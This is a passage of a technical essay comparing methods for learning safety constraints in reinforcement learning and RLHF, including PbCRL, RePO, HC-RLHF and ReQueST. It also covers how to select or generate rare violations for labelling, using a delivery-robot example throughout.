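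Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the standard model's problem. On Goal, the model classified 85% of runs correctly, compared with 87% for PbCRL. On Button, it was slightly more accurate than PbCRL but exceeded the limit by more than ten.

### Does the theorem explain the result?

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, training with the margin gives every unsafe run a higher cost than training without it. Their conclusion that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail holds in the narrow sense that more runs lie above any given positive cost. But adding one point to every unsafe run's cost would have the same effect without changing the distribution's shape, which is what their claim was about.

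The update rule limits the margin's effect. Training with the margin is the same as ordinary training from a starting cost that is lower by δ, with δ added back at the end. The margin therefore raises each unsafe run's cost by less than δ, and a shift that small can't turn a light tail into a heavy one. The proof also leaves out the comparisons and treats each run's cost as separate, although a real network computes them all with the same parameters.

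The experiments give better support. On Goal, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard model. The method seems to work in these simulations, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

PbCRL also does little to make misses count for more than false alarms. Under the modified label terms alone, a run that people label unsafe with probability p gets a cost above zero when p exceeds 1/(1 + 2σ(δ)). This cutoff is 41% when the margin δ is 1 and never falls below a third, however large δ is, so a miss can count for at most twice as much as a false alarm. The calibration step has a similar limitation, because if the predicted and observed numbers of violations match, false alarms and misses must be equal in number. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would want far more false alarms than misses.

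The tests also had plenty of violations and perfect feedback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PbCRL assumes judges' feedback has no noise or inconsistency. At the delivery robot's violation rate, about 90% of batches of 100 newly labelled runs would contain no violations. In those batches, a cost model that never predicted a violation would look perfectly calibrated.

### When safe responses offset unsafe ones

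PbCRL, like Safe RLHF, limits the average cost, so low-cost responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though its second response is unsafe.

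In one training experiment, the starting model's average cost was already below zero on the chosen prompts, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost barely reduced that share, because the model already met the limit.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). An extremely safe response then counts the same as one just inside the boundary, and the average is zero only if every response is safe. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5 and average 2.5, so the model no longer passes. In each round, RePO trains the model only for helpfulness on safe responses, and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost on unsafe ones. The weight on cost can only rise, but the team capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other, so the penalty was still finite.

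RePO used Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models, which learned from comparisons and safety labels. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe, followed by the share that GPT-4o classified as safe on a different mix of prompts.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.2-3B, cost model | Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.99% | 23.74% | 41.59% | 21.98% |
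| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO's responses also scored higher for helpfulness than Safe RLHF's on both models. This is good evidence that limiting the average cost leaves violations that training could have removed. However, GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, still found more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, though the test prompts included many malicious requests. RePO can penalise only responses that the cost model scores above zero. A response with a 30% chance of being a violation would have a cost of about −0.8, so RePO would treat it as entirely safe.

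### A high-confidence bound

The average cost measured on a sample of prompts may be lower than the true average by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. They divide the prompts into two sets and train on the first, using a pessimistic constraint that adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. They then test the trained model on the second set by calculating an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

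Take a model whose costs on 4,000 test prompts average −0.3, with a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is

$$-0.3 + 1.28 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx -0.1$$

so the model passes a limit of zero. With only 1,000 prompts the bound would be about +0.1, and it would fail. Refusing to return a model when the evidence is thin is a sensible default for a prohibition. But if the costs in this example follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses that passed have costs above zero. The method is confident about the average, and safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

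In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. That is consistent with the guarantee, but if the true failure rate were exactly 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. In single runs at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts for harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46% and lost 29%.

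HC-RLHF has two larger problems. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, without safety labels to fix its zero point, so guaranteeing that the average cost is below zero doesn't guarantee that anything is safe. Its test also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when violations are rare and serious. Suppose a clean response scores −0.05 and a violation, which happens once in 10,000 responses, scores 1,000. The true average is +0.05, above the limit of zero. But a test of 4,000 prompts would produce no violations 67% of the time, and the model would then pass.

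Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires a known range of costs instead of a bell curve. In this example it would add about 17 to the average, so no model could pass. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 460 million prompts. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts after release resemble the test prompts, but people looking for a way around the rule will try to write prompts that don't.

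In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a later paper by members of the same group, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) concede that limits on the average, including high-confidence ones, can miss rare catastrophes. Their method, RAD, compares the new policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, and can give extra weight to the most harmful responses. They report better harmlessness than Safe RLHF with similar helpfulness. As written, though, the constraint adds up only the parts of the distribution where the new policy is better. Without the extra weighting, a policy could therefore satisfy it by making ordinary responses milder while its worst 0.1% became more harmful.

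Another option is to train on the worst outcomes directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction of responses. If each violation by the delivery robot has a cost of 1 and clean runs have a cost of 0, the ordinary average is 0.001, but the average over the worst 1% of runs is 0.1. This gives rare violations much more weight in training, provided the cost model recognises them and the sample contains some.

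### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change both the cost model and the penalty. Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people or language models wrote and people labelled safe or unsafe. It uses no comparisons, and its output is a probability between 0 and 1. (The reward model still learns from comparisons.) Training then maximises

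$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \max(\text{average cost} - d,\; 0)$$

where d is the limit and λ stays fixed. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one disappears once the policy is within the limit.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) warns against fixing λ in advance, which it calls the "scalarization fallacy". The warning applies to ordinary penalties, but the modified penalty avoids at least one form of the problem. No fixed ordinary penalty solves the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, but when sin x may be at most 0.5, the modified penalty finds the right answer with any λ above about 1.73.

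Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If the largest reward is 10 and the operator tolerates an excess of 0.001, the theorem requires λ to be at least 10,000. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward; otherwise, λ may need to be twice as large. Their experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial and error, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained.

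The guarantee also covers only the average. The penalty is based on max(average cost − d, 0), whereas RePO applies the maximum to each response before averaging. With a limit of 0.01, a model could produce one certain violation in every 100 responses and incur no penalty, provided the other 99 were perfectly safe. Pandit and colleagues say they enforce safety on average because a constraint on every response would make training brittle.

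To separate the effects of their two changes, they trained a model with each combination, and people judged the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjustable | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

On its own, the new cost model, a classifier, helped more than the new penalty, which suggests that recognising violations matters at least as much as how they are penalised in training. This conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding that replacing their cost model with a plain classifier made training less effective. The new classifier's training data concentrated on jailbreaks and on harmless responses with alarming words, and the test prompts came from the same collection, so better-targeted labels may explain much of the difference.

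Of the three remedies, only RePO penalises an individual violation when the average is acceptable, and only HC-RLHF can end without returning a model. A developer could combine them by applying HC-RLHF's test to the share of responses that contain a violation, but would still need a reliable way to recognise violations and enough test prompts to elicit some.

### The case against excess caution

A method can easily avoid misses by forbidding nearly everything. RLSF overestimates costs when its feedback covers long stretches of behaviour. On the Goal task, its average cost was only 8.20, against a limit of 20, but its return was 5.78, about a quarter of PbCRL's. When Pandit and colleagues raised their fixed penalty to 30, every response they plotted moved into the safe region, including those to jailbreak prompts, but many became much less helpful.

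They also think that Bradley–Terry cost models are too harsh, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. If judges keep calling one safe response more harmful than an even safer one, the comparisons can push the first response's cost above zero even though it is labeled safe. But their worked example fixes the safer response's cost at −0.9. If training could also lower that cost, it could satisfy both the comparisons and the labels.

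Their measurements are more persuasive than the example. They trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's data and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled responses, 534 of them unsafe.

| Cost model | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0 of 534 | 422 of 466 |
| New classifier | 8 of 534 | 22 of 466 |

The new classifier is far better if the two mistakes are equally bad. It raises 400 fewer false alarms than Safe RLHF's model but misses eight more violations, so Safe RLHF's model is the better choice on this test if a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the new classifier's mistakes are about 19 times as bad in total as those of Safe RLHF's model.

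That calculation depends on more than half of the responses being unsafe. Suppose the error rates stay the same but only 1 response in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of a million responses, Safe RLHF's model would miss none and raise about 905,000 false alarms, while the classifier would miss 15 and raise about 47,000. For the two to break even, a miss would have to be about 57,000 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 50 times. Rarity therefore strengthens the case against a strict rule, because almost everything it blocks is harmless. Even with the classifier, about 98% of alarms would be false.

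A ratio above 57,000 may well be right for nerve-agent instructions, but it would be far too high for insults or scuffed paintwork, and a single cautious boundary for all of them would make the system nearly useless. Safe RLHF's model was also barely more selective in this test than a rule that forbids everything, which would have missed no violations and raised 466 false alarms. The model's overall accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported on their own test data, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

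For someone who cares about the eight misses, lowering the classifier's cutoff is a better option than switching to the harsher model. It might catch those eight with far fewer than 400 extra false alarms, but Pandit and colleagues don't report results at other cutoffs, so the exact number isn't clear.

The operator can also ask a person before deciding. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss 1,000 and a reliable human check 0.1. Checking then has a lower expected loss than either allowing or forbidding the behaviour whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%. This makes caution much less harmful, since a harmless run is only briefly delayed. But an average run by the delivery robot has a p of 0.1%, well inside that range, so at first the operator would be checking nearly all of them.

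## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Nobody has time to check every delivery by hand, so the operator must choose which runs to show a judge. Researchers call this query selection, or active learning when the choice depends on earlier answers. The operator can get clear advice from the theory about violations already on file, but much less help in finding new kinds.

### How much a comparison can teach

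Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two scores is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability that the judge picks the first run. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.25. A pair with a gap of 5 contributes about 0.007, so the operator would need about 38 such pairs to learn as much as from one pair with equal scores. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

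Most ties are useless for learning a prohibition, though, because they are between clean runs, and only mixed pairs give direct evidence about the penalty. If x lists a run's features, a comparison of A and B contributes

$$q(1-q)\,(x_A-x_B)(x_A-x_B)^{\top}$$

to what the data reveal about the weight on each feature. The most informative pair is therefore a near tie between very different runs, such as a quick trip through the play area and a clean run that arrives late.

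Measuring a five-point penalty with a standard error of 0.5 took about 600 mixed pairs when the two runs were otherwise equally good. The table shows how that number falls when the clean run is late, if the operator already knows how many points judges deduct for lateness.

| Points lost by the clean run for lateness | Judges choose the clean run | Information per pair | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
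| 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 600 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 16 |

A judge who treats the rule as a true prohibition never reaches a tie, but the operator can still find a useful lower bound on the penalty by making the clean run later. Suppose no shortcut could save more than an hour, and an hour is worth 60 points. The operator shows judges a clean run that is an hour late and a punctual run through the play area. If they choose the clean run 20 times out of 20, the operator can be 95% confident that the penalty is at least 61.8 points, which is more than any shortcut could gain. Careless mistakes also do less harm in this comparison. When the two runs were equally quick, a 5% error rate held the fitted penalty down to 2.9, but when the clean run is an hour late, the same error rate would give 62.9.

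I think this is the best use of a few known violations, but the operator must know which runs contain them. The operator must also have measured the 60 points through many comparisons of clean runs that are closer in value, because judges would almost never prefer the late run if they compared it directly with a punctual one.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a judge's inattention by multiplying the score gap by a factor β, which changes the information from a comparison to β²q(1 − q). At a tie, a judge with β = 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as an attentive one. At a gap of 5, the inattentive judge provides more, about 0.018 compared with 0.007, because occasional mistakes reveal the size of the gap. But this only helps if the operator knows β. Otherwise, an operator who uses only one kind of comparison can't tell a large gap and a careless judge from a small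 gap and a careful one.

### Choosing pairs automatically

Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal design, which adds up the contributions of the pairs in a batch and looks for the batch whose total has the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the pairs are informative about every combination of features. If one feature marks violations, a batch with no mixed pairs has a determinant of zero, so the method favors batches that include some. Entropy sampling, a simpler method, picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. At the robot's violation rate, nearly all of those would be pairs of clean runs.

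The team compared eight selection methods using responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Existing reward models answered the pairwise comparisons in place of people. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier data were the most efficient for learning to rank responses and gave the most stable results. However, the team measured the overall ranking and the quality of the best of 500 responses, neither of which would reveal much about a rule that matters in one response in a thousand. The features also came from the reward model's last layer. If that layer doesn't represent violations, D-optimal design won't specifically select comparisons that include them.

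Selecting comparisons can also make a judge's biases matter more. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the errors of a language model judge may cancel out over ordinary comparisons but not over the selected ones.

### Asking for the boundary as well

No choice of pairs reveals where the forbidden region starts, because comparisons don't fix a zero point. Sometimes the operator can ask people directly where it starts. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) has people state the limits they want, and includes a case study on radiotherapy for cervical cancer. This works when people can name the quantity that needs a limit.

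Another option is to combine a ranking with a label. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a person to rank several items and mark the last one that belongs to the positive class. A judge could rank four robot runs from safest to least safe and mark the last acceptable one, which would give the operator six comparisons and four safety labels.

In their test on classifying the sentiment of words, simulated annotators based on human ratings needed 1,310 single labels but only 191 rankings of four words to reach 75% accuracy. People took about 17 seconds per ranking and 4 seconds per label, so the total time fell by less, from about 95 minutes to 55. If the operator chose runs at random, only about 1 in 250 lists of four would include a violation.

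### ACOL: asking only about options that could win

An operator needs to know only about the violations that a reward-maximising robot might choose. Lindner and colleagues used this idea in Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL). The learner starts with a fixed list of options, such as routes or driving controllers, and the reward for each. It learns the unknown constraint from noisy numerical readings of how far each option is from the limit, not from comparisons.

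Their first theorem gives the least number of queries that could work. Write φᵀx for the true constraint value of an option with features x, with zero as the limit, and δ for the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the expected number of queries is at least

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\right)\;\max_{x}\;\frac{\lVert x\rVert^{2}_{A^{-1}}}{(\varphi^{\top}x)^{2}}$$

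The numerator measures how uncertain the learner remains about x, given how it divides its queries among the options. The denominator is the squared distance from the limit. With δ = 0.05 and a numerator of 1, an option 0.1 from the limit needs at least 424 queries, and one 0.05 away needs about 1,700. The maximum covers only options whose reward is at least as high as that of the best permitted option, so options with lower reward don't affect it, whether or not they break the rule.

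The best option is unknown at the start, so ACOL narrows the list as it goes. It keeps a confidence interval for each option's constraint value and stops investigating an option once the interval shows that it is permitted or forbidden. It also drops any option with a lower reward than one already shown to be permitted. Then it chooses queries that reduce uncertainty about the rest. If the delivery robot's main path is known to be allowed, for example, ACOL never needs to query a slower route across the play area.

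In an artificial test, adding dimensions that didn't affect the answer left ACOL's query count unchanged, while simpler methods needed more queries. In the driving simulation, with yes-or-no feedback, ACOL needed about 100,000 queries. Narrowing the confidence intervals by hand reduced this to about 1,000, and ACOL still found the right controller but lost its guarantee.

Even when the team retuned the penalty for each driving scenario, the car always earned less reward with the smallest penalty that kept it within the limit than with the constraint. This supports using a constraint once the developer has one, but it doesn't show how well a partly learned constraint would carry over to a new scenario.

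ACOL saves queries by ignoring routes that can't be the best choice under current conditions, and I think this is a real problem when conditions change. If roadworks close the main path, the slow route across the play area may become the fastest one left, and the operator has never asked about it. ACOL would have to resume queries before the robot left the depot. The method also allows violations while it learns, which is fine in a simulator. Lindner and colleagues found that a learner restricted to options it already knew were permitted needed far more queries.

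### RLSF: asking about anything new

The robot's operator doesn't have a fixed list of routes, because the robot's behaviour changes as it trains. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, designed RLSF for this situation, using safety labels instead of comparisons. A judge watches a whole run, then labels each segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. In the experiments, software supplied the labels from the true costs.

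The natural way to learn from such labels is to multiply the predicted probabilities that each step is safe, as TraCeS does. Over a long segment, this product can collapse towards zero. For example, a hundred steps that are each 95% likely to be safe give a product of 0.6%. Chirra and colleagues say that such collapses make training unstable. They use a simpler surrogate loss instead, giving every step its segment's label and training an ordinary classifier on the steps.

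With enough data, the classifier outputs, for each step, the share of that step's appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lane leading to the north gate appears in ten violating runs and four clean ones. Its share is 4 in 14, so RLSF treats the lane as unsafe, although only the play area beyond it is off limits. The main path appears in thousands of clean runs, so RLSF still treats it as safe.

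If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the ideal classifier can only err towards caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on learned costs is also within the limit on true costs. But the proof assumes that the feedback includes every state, and the robot's operator has no feedback about the gap in the hedge.

To decide which runs to label, RLSF converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share. A state is novel if no labelled run has contained its code, and the judge sees every run with enough novel states. The number of queries falls as the policy reaches fewer novel states.

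The team compared novelty sampling with random sampling and with entropy sampling, which here chooses the runs for which the classifier's safety prediction is least certain. Those two methods had 2,000 queries each, while novelty sampling used about 1,950. Novelty sampling did best and random sampling did worst, but each method had only three training runs. With labels on whole runs and a limit of zero, the full method produced violations in 0.01% of steps on a swimming task and 1.9% on a task that confined a robot to part of a circle.

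Novelty sampling has an important advantage for prohibitions because it can select a run even when the classifier doesn't predict a violation. The first run through the hedge would go to a judge just because the robot had never been there. But if the code were too coarse to distinguish the gap from the lane beside it, the run would look familiar and no judge would see it.

### Why uncertainty sampling can miss rare violations

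Entropy sampling is a form of uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples the current model is least certain how to classify. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues explain in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) why this fails when a class is extremely rare. A classifier can't be uncertain about a class it has never observed, so the learner may use all its queries before it finds one example of that class.

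If the robot's operator labels 1,000 runs selected no better than at random, there is a 37% chance that none contains a violation. For a kind that makes up 1% of violations, such as following a pedestrian in, the chance of seeing none is 99%. Until a violation turns up, every label is "safe", and the classifier's remaining uncertainty is about unusual but harmless runs.

Finding one kind of violation can make other kinds harder to find. Suppose the first labelled violations all went through the north gate. The classifier learns that runs near that gate may be violations, so uncertainty sampling selects more of them. A violation that goes through the hedge instead looks like hundreds of clean runs along the grass verge. The classifier predicts with high confidence that it is safe, so it ranks near the bottom of the list for labelling.

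Spreading queries evenly over all the data isn't a reliable solution. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) found that a method designed to cover the whole pool never beat random sampling in their setting. Rare concepts occupy so little of the pool that such a method mostly labels common examples. Their own method, SEALS, considers only the nearest neighbours of examples that already have labels. For concepts as rare as 1 image in 50,000, it found nearly as many positive examples as searching the whole pool, with as little as a thousandth of the computation. But it needs a few positive examples to start, and the neighbours of a north-gate violation are mostly other trips through the north gate.

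### The value of one example

In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) calculated how much it helps to have a person find an example. Suppose the positive class is an unknown interval somewhere between 0 and 1. A learner that can only ask for labels needs on the order of 1/ε of them to learn the interval with error ε. Given one point inside the interval, the learner needs only on the order of ln(1/ε) labels, because it can find each end by binary search.

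If a hedge a kilometre long has a gap one metre wide, checking it point by point could take about 1,000 labels before one lands in the gap. Once someone points to the gap, at most 17 labels will locate each end to the nearest centimetre, so nearly all the labelling goes into finding the first example.

Beygelzimer and colleagues turn this into a general method by adding a search oracle. The learner gives the oracle the set of all rules that fit the labels so far, and the oracle returns an example that every rule in the set gets wrong or reports that none exists. The learner starts with the rule "nothing is a violation". The first counterexample forces it to allow for one forbidden interval, and a later one may force it to allow for two. Between searches, it uses ordinary labels to refine the boundaries. If there are three forbidden intervals and the target error is 0.001, the learner needs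 at most about 13 searches.

In practice, the oracle is a person who finds examples with a search engine or makes them up. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech filter, where a quick web search finds plenty of hate speech but a random batch of text may contain none. A chatbot developer can likewise write a request for nerve-agent instructions, as in red-teaming, without waiting for a user to send one.

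However, the guarantee holds only if the oracle is right when it reports that there are no counterexamples. A person acting as the oracle may miss one, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about it. People are also better at finding violations they can already imagine.

Hartford and colleagues automate part of the search. For a rare meaning of a word, such as "bass" the fish, they start from one dictionary example and look for sentences with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. They stop searching for a meaning once they can show that it is rarer than a chosen threshold. This stopping rule suits a dictionary but not a prohibition, because violations are unacceptable even when they are rare.

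### GALAXY

Once the operator has at least one violation, uncertainty sampling can still waste labels. A classifier trained mostly on safe runs tends to misplace its 50% line, so every run near the line may be safe. *GALAXY* (Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) searches for where the labels change instead of relying on that line.

Suppose 1,000 runs are ranked by their predicted chance of being a violation, with a known violation at the top and a known clean run at the bottom. GALAXY first queries the run in the middle. If it's clean, the change from violations to clean runs must be higher up, so GALAXY queries run 250, then run 125 if that one is clean too, and so on. After about ten labels, it has found the last violation and the first clean run. It then queries runs on both sides of that point, retrains the classifier and ranks the runs again.

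Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives a much better balance of labels when the ranking is correct. In one case their theorem covers, the first ten queries all return safe runs, and at most about 1 in 1,000 of the runs in doubt are violations. The search still finds, on average, at least one violation for every 14 safe runs, while uncertainty sampling may find none.

On a set of house-number images, GALAXY needed 1,700 labels to reach 92% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while the next best method needed 2,500. The rare class made up about 7% of that data. In the most extreme test it made up 1%, still ten times the robot's violation rate. GALAXY also starts with a random batch, of 100 labels in these experiments. A batch that small from the robot's log would usually contain no violation, leaving GALAXY without examples of both classes to search between. If the classifier ranks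 the hedge run among the safest, GALAXY will search the wrong part of the list.

### A test with a known blind spot

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether a learner can discover kinds of violation missing from its first examples. They used social media comments that people had already labelled. The target was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training data. The learner started with 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments, then chose 1,000 more to be labelled over ten rounds. The table shows the share of hateful comments that the final classifier caught, averaged over 25 runs.

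| Selection method | Hate against Muslims | Hate against other religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Least confidence | 10% | 2% |
| Core-Set | 30% | 16% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Least confidence, the standard form of uncertainty sampling, did much worse than random sampling. Silcock and Löwe attribute this to the classifier confidently labelling hatred of other groups as harmless, so that the learner seldom asked about it.

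Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects for labelling the comments least like those already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 were about groups missing from the initial set. Like RLSF's novelty sampling, it worked because it doesn't rely on the current estimate of what is forbidden. Core-Set also selects comments far from the labelled ones, but it did no better than random sampling. Silcock and Löwe have no explanation for the difference, so I wouldn't assume that every measure of novelty works.

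The same experiment on news articles had a very different result. The team cut the target class, world news and sport, down to 1% of the articles, and the initial examples were all world news. Every method except random sampling caught between 86% and 91% of the sports articles. Sport is easy to recognise after a few examples, while hate speech is hard to separate from other comments even with a good sample. Entering a play area is probably easy to recognise too, but much of what developers want a chatbot to refuse is probably hard to recognise, like hate speech.

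Even the best method missed 45% of the hate speech against other groups, which is far too much for a prohibition. With every method, more than 80% of flagged comments were false alarms. Discriminative active learning caught three times as much of the unfamiliar hate speech as random sampling did. That difference matters most here, but the usual summary score, which combines misses and false alarms, obscured it. Discriminative active learning scored 0.16 and random sampling 0.13, and neither was significantly worse than the best method's 0.18.

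### Correcting for oversampling

All these methods aim to give the learner more violations than it would meet by chance. This changes what a classifier's probabilities mean. If the operator keeps every labelled violation but only 1 in every 999 clean runs, so that violations make up 50% of the training data instead of 0.1%, the classifier will greatly overestimate how common violations are.

For logistic regression, the correction is simple. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the standard theorem: sampling by outcome leaves the effect of each feature unchanged and shifts the intercept, the constant term in the log-odds, by the logarithm of the ratio of the two sampling rates. Here the shift is

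$$\ln\frac{1}{1/999}=\ln 999\approx 6.9$$

The operator subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds to get the true risk. For a run, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 0.1%, and 99% becomes about 9%.

This shift happens to be almost the same size as the adjustment for a miss that is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at a true risk of about 0.1%. That true risk corresponds to a predicted risk of 50% on the oversampled data, so the uncorrected classifier's boundary is already in the right place. An operator who lowered the uncorrected threshold to 0.1% would be counting the adjustment twice, and the robot would avoid anything with a true risk above one in a million.

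Pairwise comparisons don't need this correction, because a constant added to every score cancels. Shen and colleagues leave the constant out, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. The operator can make half of all comparisons mixed pairs without biasing the penalty if the model is right and the operator chooses pairs by what the runs contain rather than by how judges answered.

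If the model is wrong, oversampling can distort the other coefficients as well as the constant. In an example from *Local case-control sampling* (2013), exposure to oatmeal multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 4 in the full population. After balanced sampling, the same regression gives a multiplier of 0.44, which reverses the conclusion. One remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its sampling rate, so that each clean run the operator kept counts 999 times.

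Pukdee and colleagues proved that comparisons have the same weakness when the Bradley–Terry model is false. The operator can use this weakness to fix the roadworks ranking, which put the shortcut above the detour, by asking for more comparisons directly between the two.

Both the intercept correction and the weights require known sampling rates. The operator knows these rates when drawing runs from a log, but a violation that someone finds by searching or stages on purpose has no known rate. Such examples can still help train a classifier to recognize violations. To estimate how likely a violation is, the operator also needs a random sample of ordinary runs.

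## Producing violations to learn from

If no recorded run goes through the gap in the hedge, the operator can produce one. Someone could steer the robot through the gap while the play area is closed, or simulate the run. A chatbot developer can pay people to ask for things that the chatbot must refuse. The violations collected this way depend on what people think to produce, and they may differ from real ones in ways that mislead a cost model.

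### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for having people judge unsafe behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. ReQueST first trains a simulator on recorded behaviour, then uses it to generate hypothetical runs. A person labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the robot plans by trying actions in the simulator and choosing those with the highest predicted reward. Reddy and colleagues mention that pairwise comparisons could replace the labels, but they didn't test this.

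ReQueST composes four kinds of run:

- Runs that several copies of the reward model disagree about. These are often close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.
- Runs with the highest predicted reward. If a judge labels one of these unsafe, the operator has caught the reward model overrating a violation before the robot acts on it.
- Runs with the lowest predicted reward, which add more examples of what the reward model already suspects is unsafe.
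- Runs that are as different as possible from those already labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

RLSF also looks for novel runs, and uncertainty sampling for doubtful ones, but both choose from runs that already exist.

A run composed only to be extreme may make no physical sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

J measures how well the run serves its purpose, for example by how much the copies of the reward model disagree about it. The simulator supplies p(τ), the probability of the run, and λ is the weight on realism. Suppose the robot passes through a wall into the sandpit in one run, with J = 10 and ln p = −20, and drives in through the gate in another, with J = 6 and ln p = −5. With λ = 0, ReQueST selects the run through the wall, which scores 10 against 6. With λ = 0.5, it selects the run through the gate,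 which scores 3.5 against 0.

A weight on realism mostly doesn't exclude violations, even though they are rare, because p covers only where the run starts and how the world responds to the robot's actions, not how likely the robot is to choose them. Driving through an open gate counts as realistic even if the robot has never done it. But a large λ would tend to leave out accidents such as a skid on ice, which is an unlikely result of an ordinary action.

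### A trap that the training data never showed

The clearest test of ReQueST used a simple map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. During training, the agent started in the goal's corner and had little reason to go near the trap. In the final test, it started in the trap's corner and had to get around the trap.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that requested labels only for states the agent reached in training. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop, and in the other it moved at random. Neither method learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

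The team designed this test to favour hypothetical queries. They set λ to 0, and each query could show the agent jumping from its starting point to any position on the map. They wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them, and software did the labelling. When they tested the reward models from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Its advantage came from learning about places that the training runs had missed.

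Choosing positions at random from the whole map also worked, though it needed more labels. The same method would work for the delivery robot. If the play area covers 5% of the estate, 60 random positions have about a 95% chance of including at least one inside it, whereas 60 random runs from the log have a 6% chance of including a violation. A chatbot developer has no such map of possible responses to sample from.

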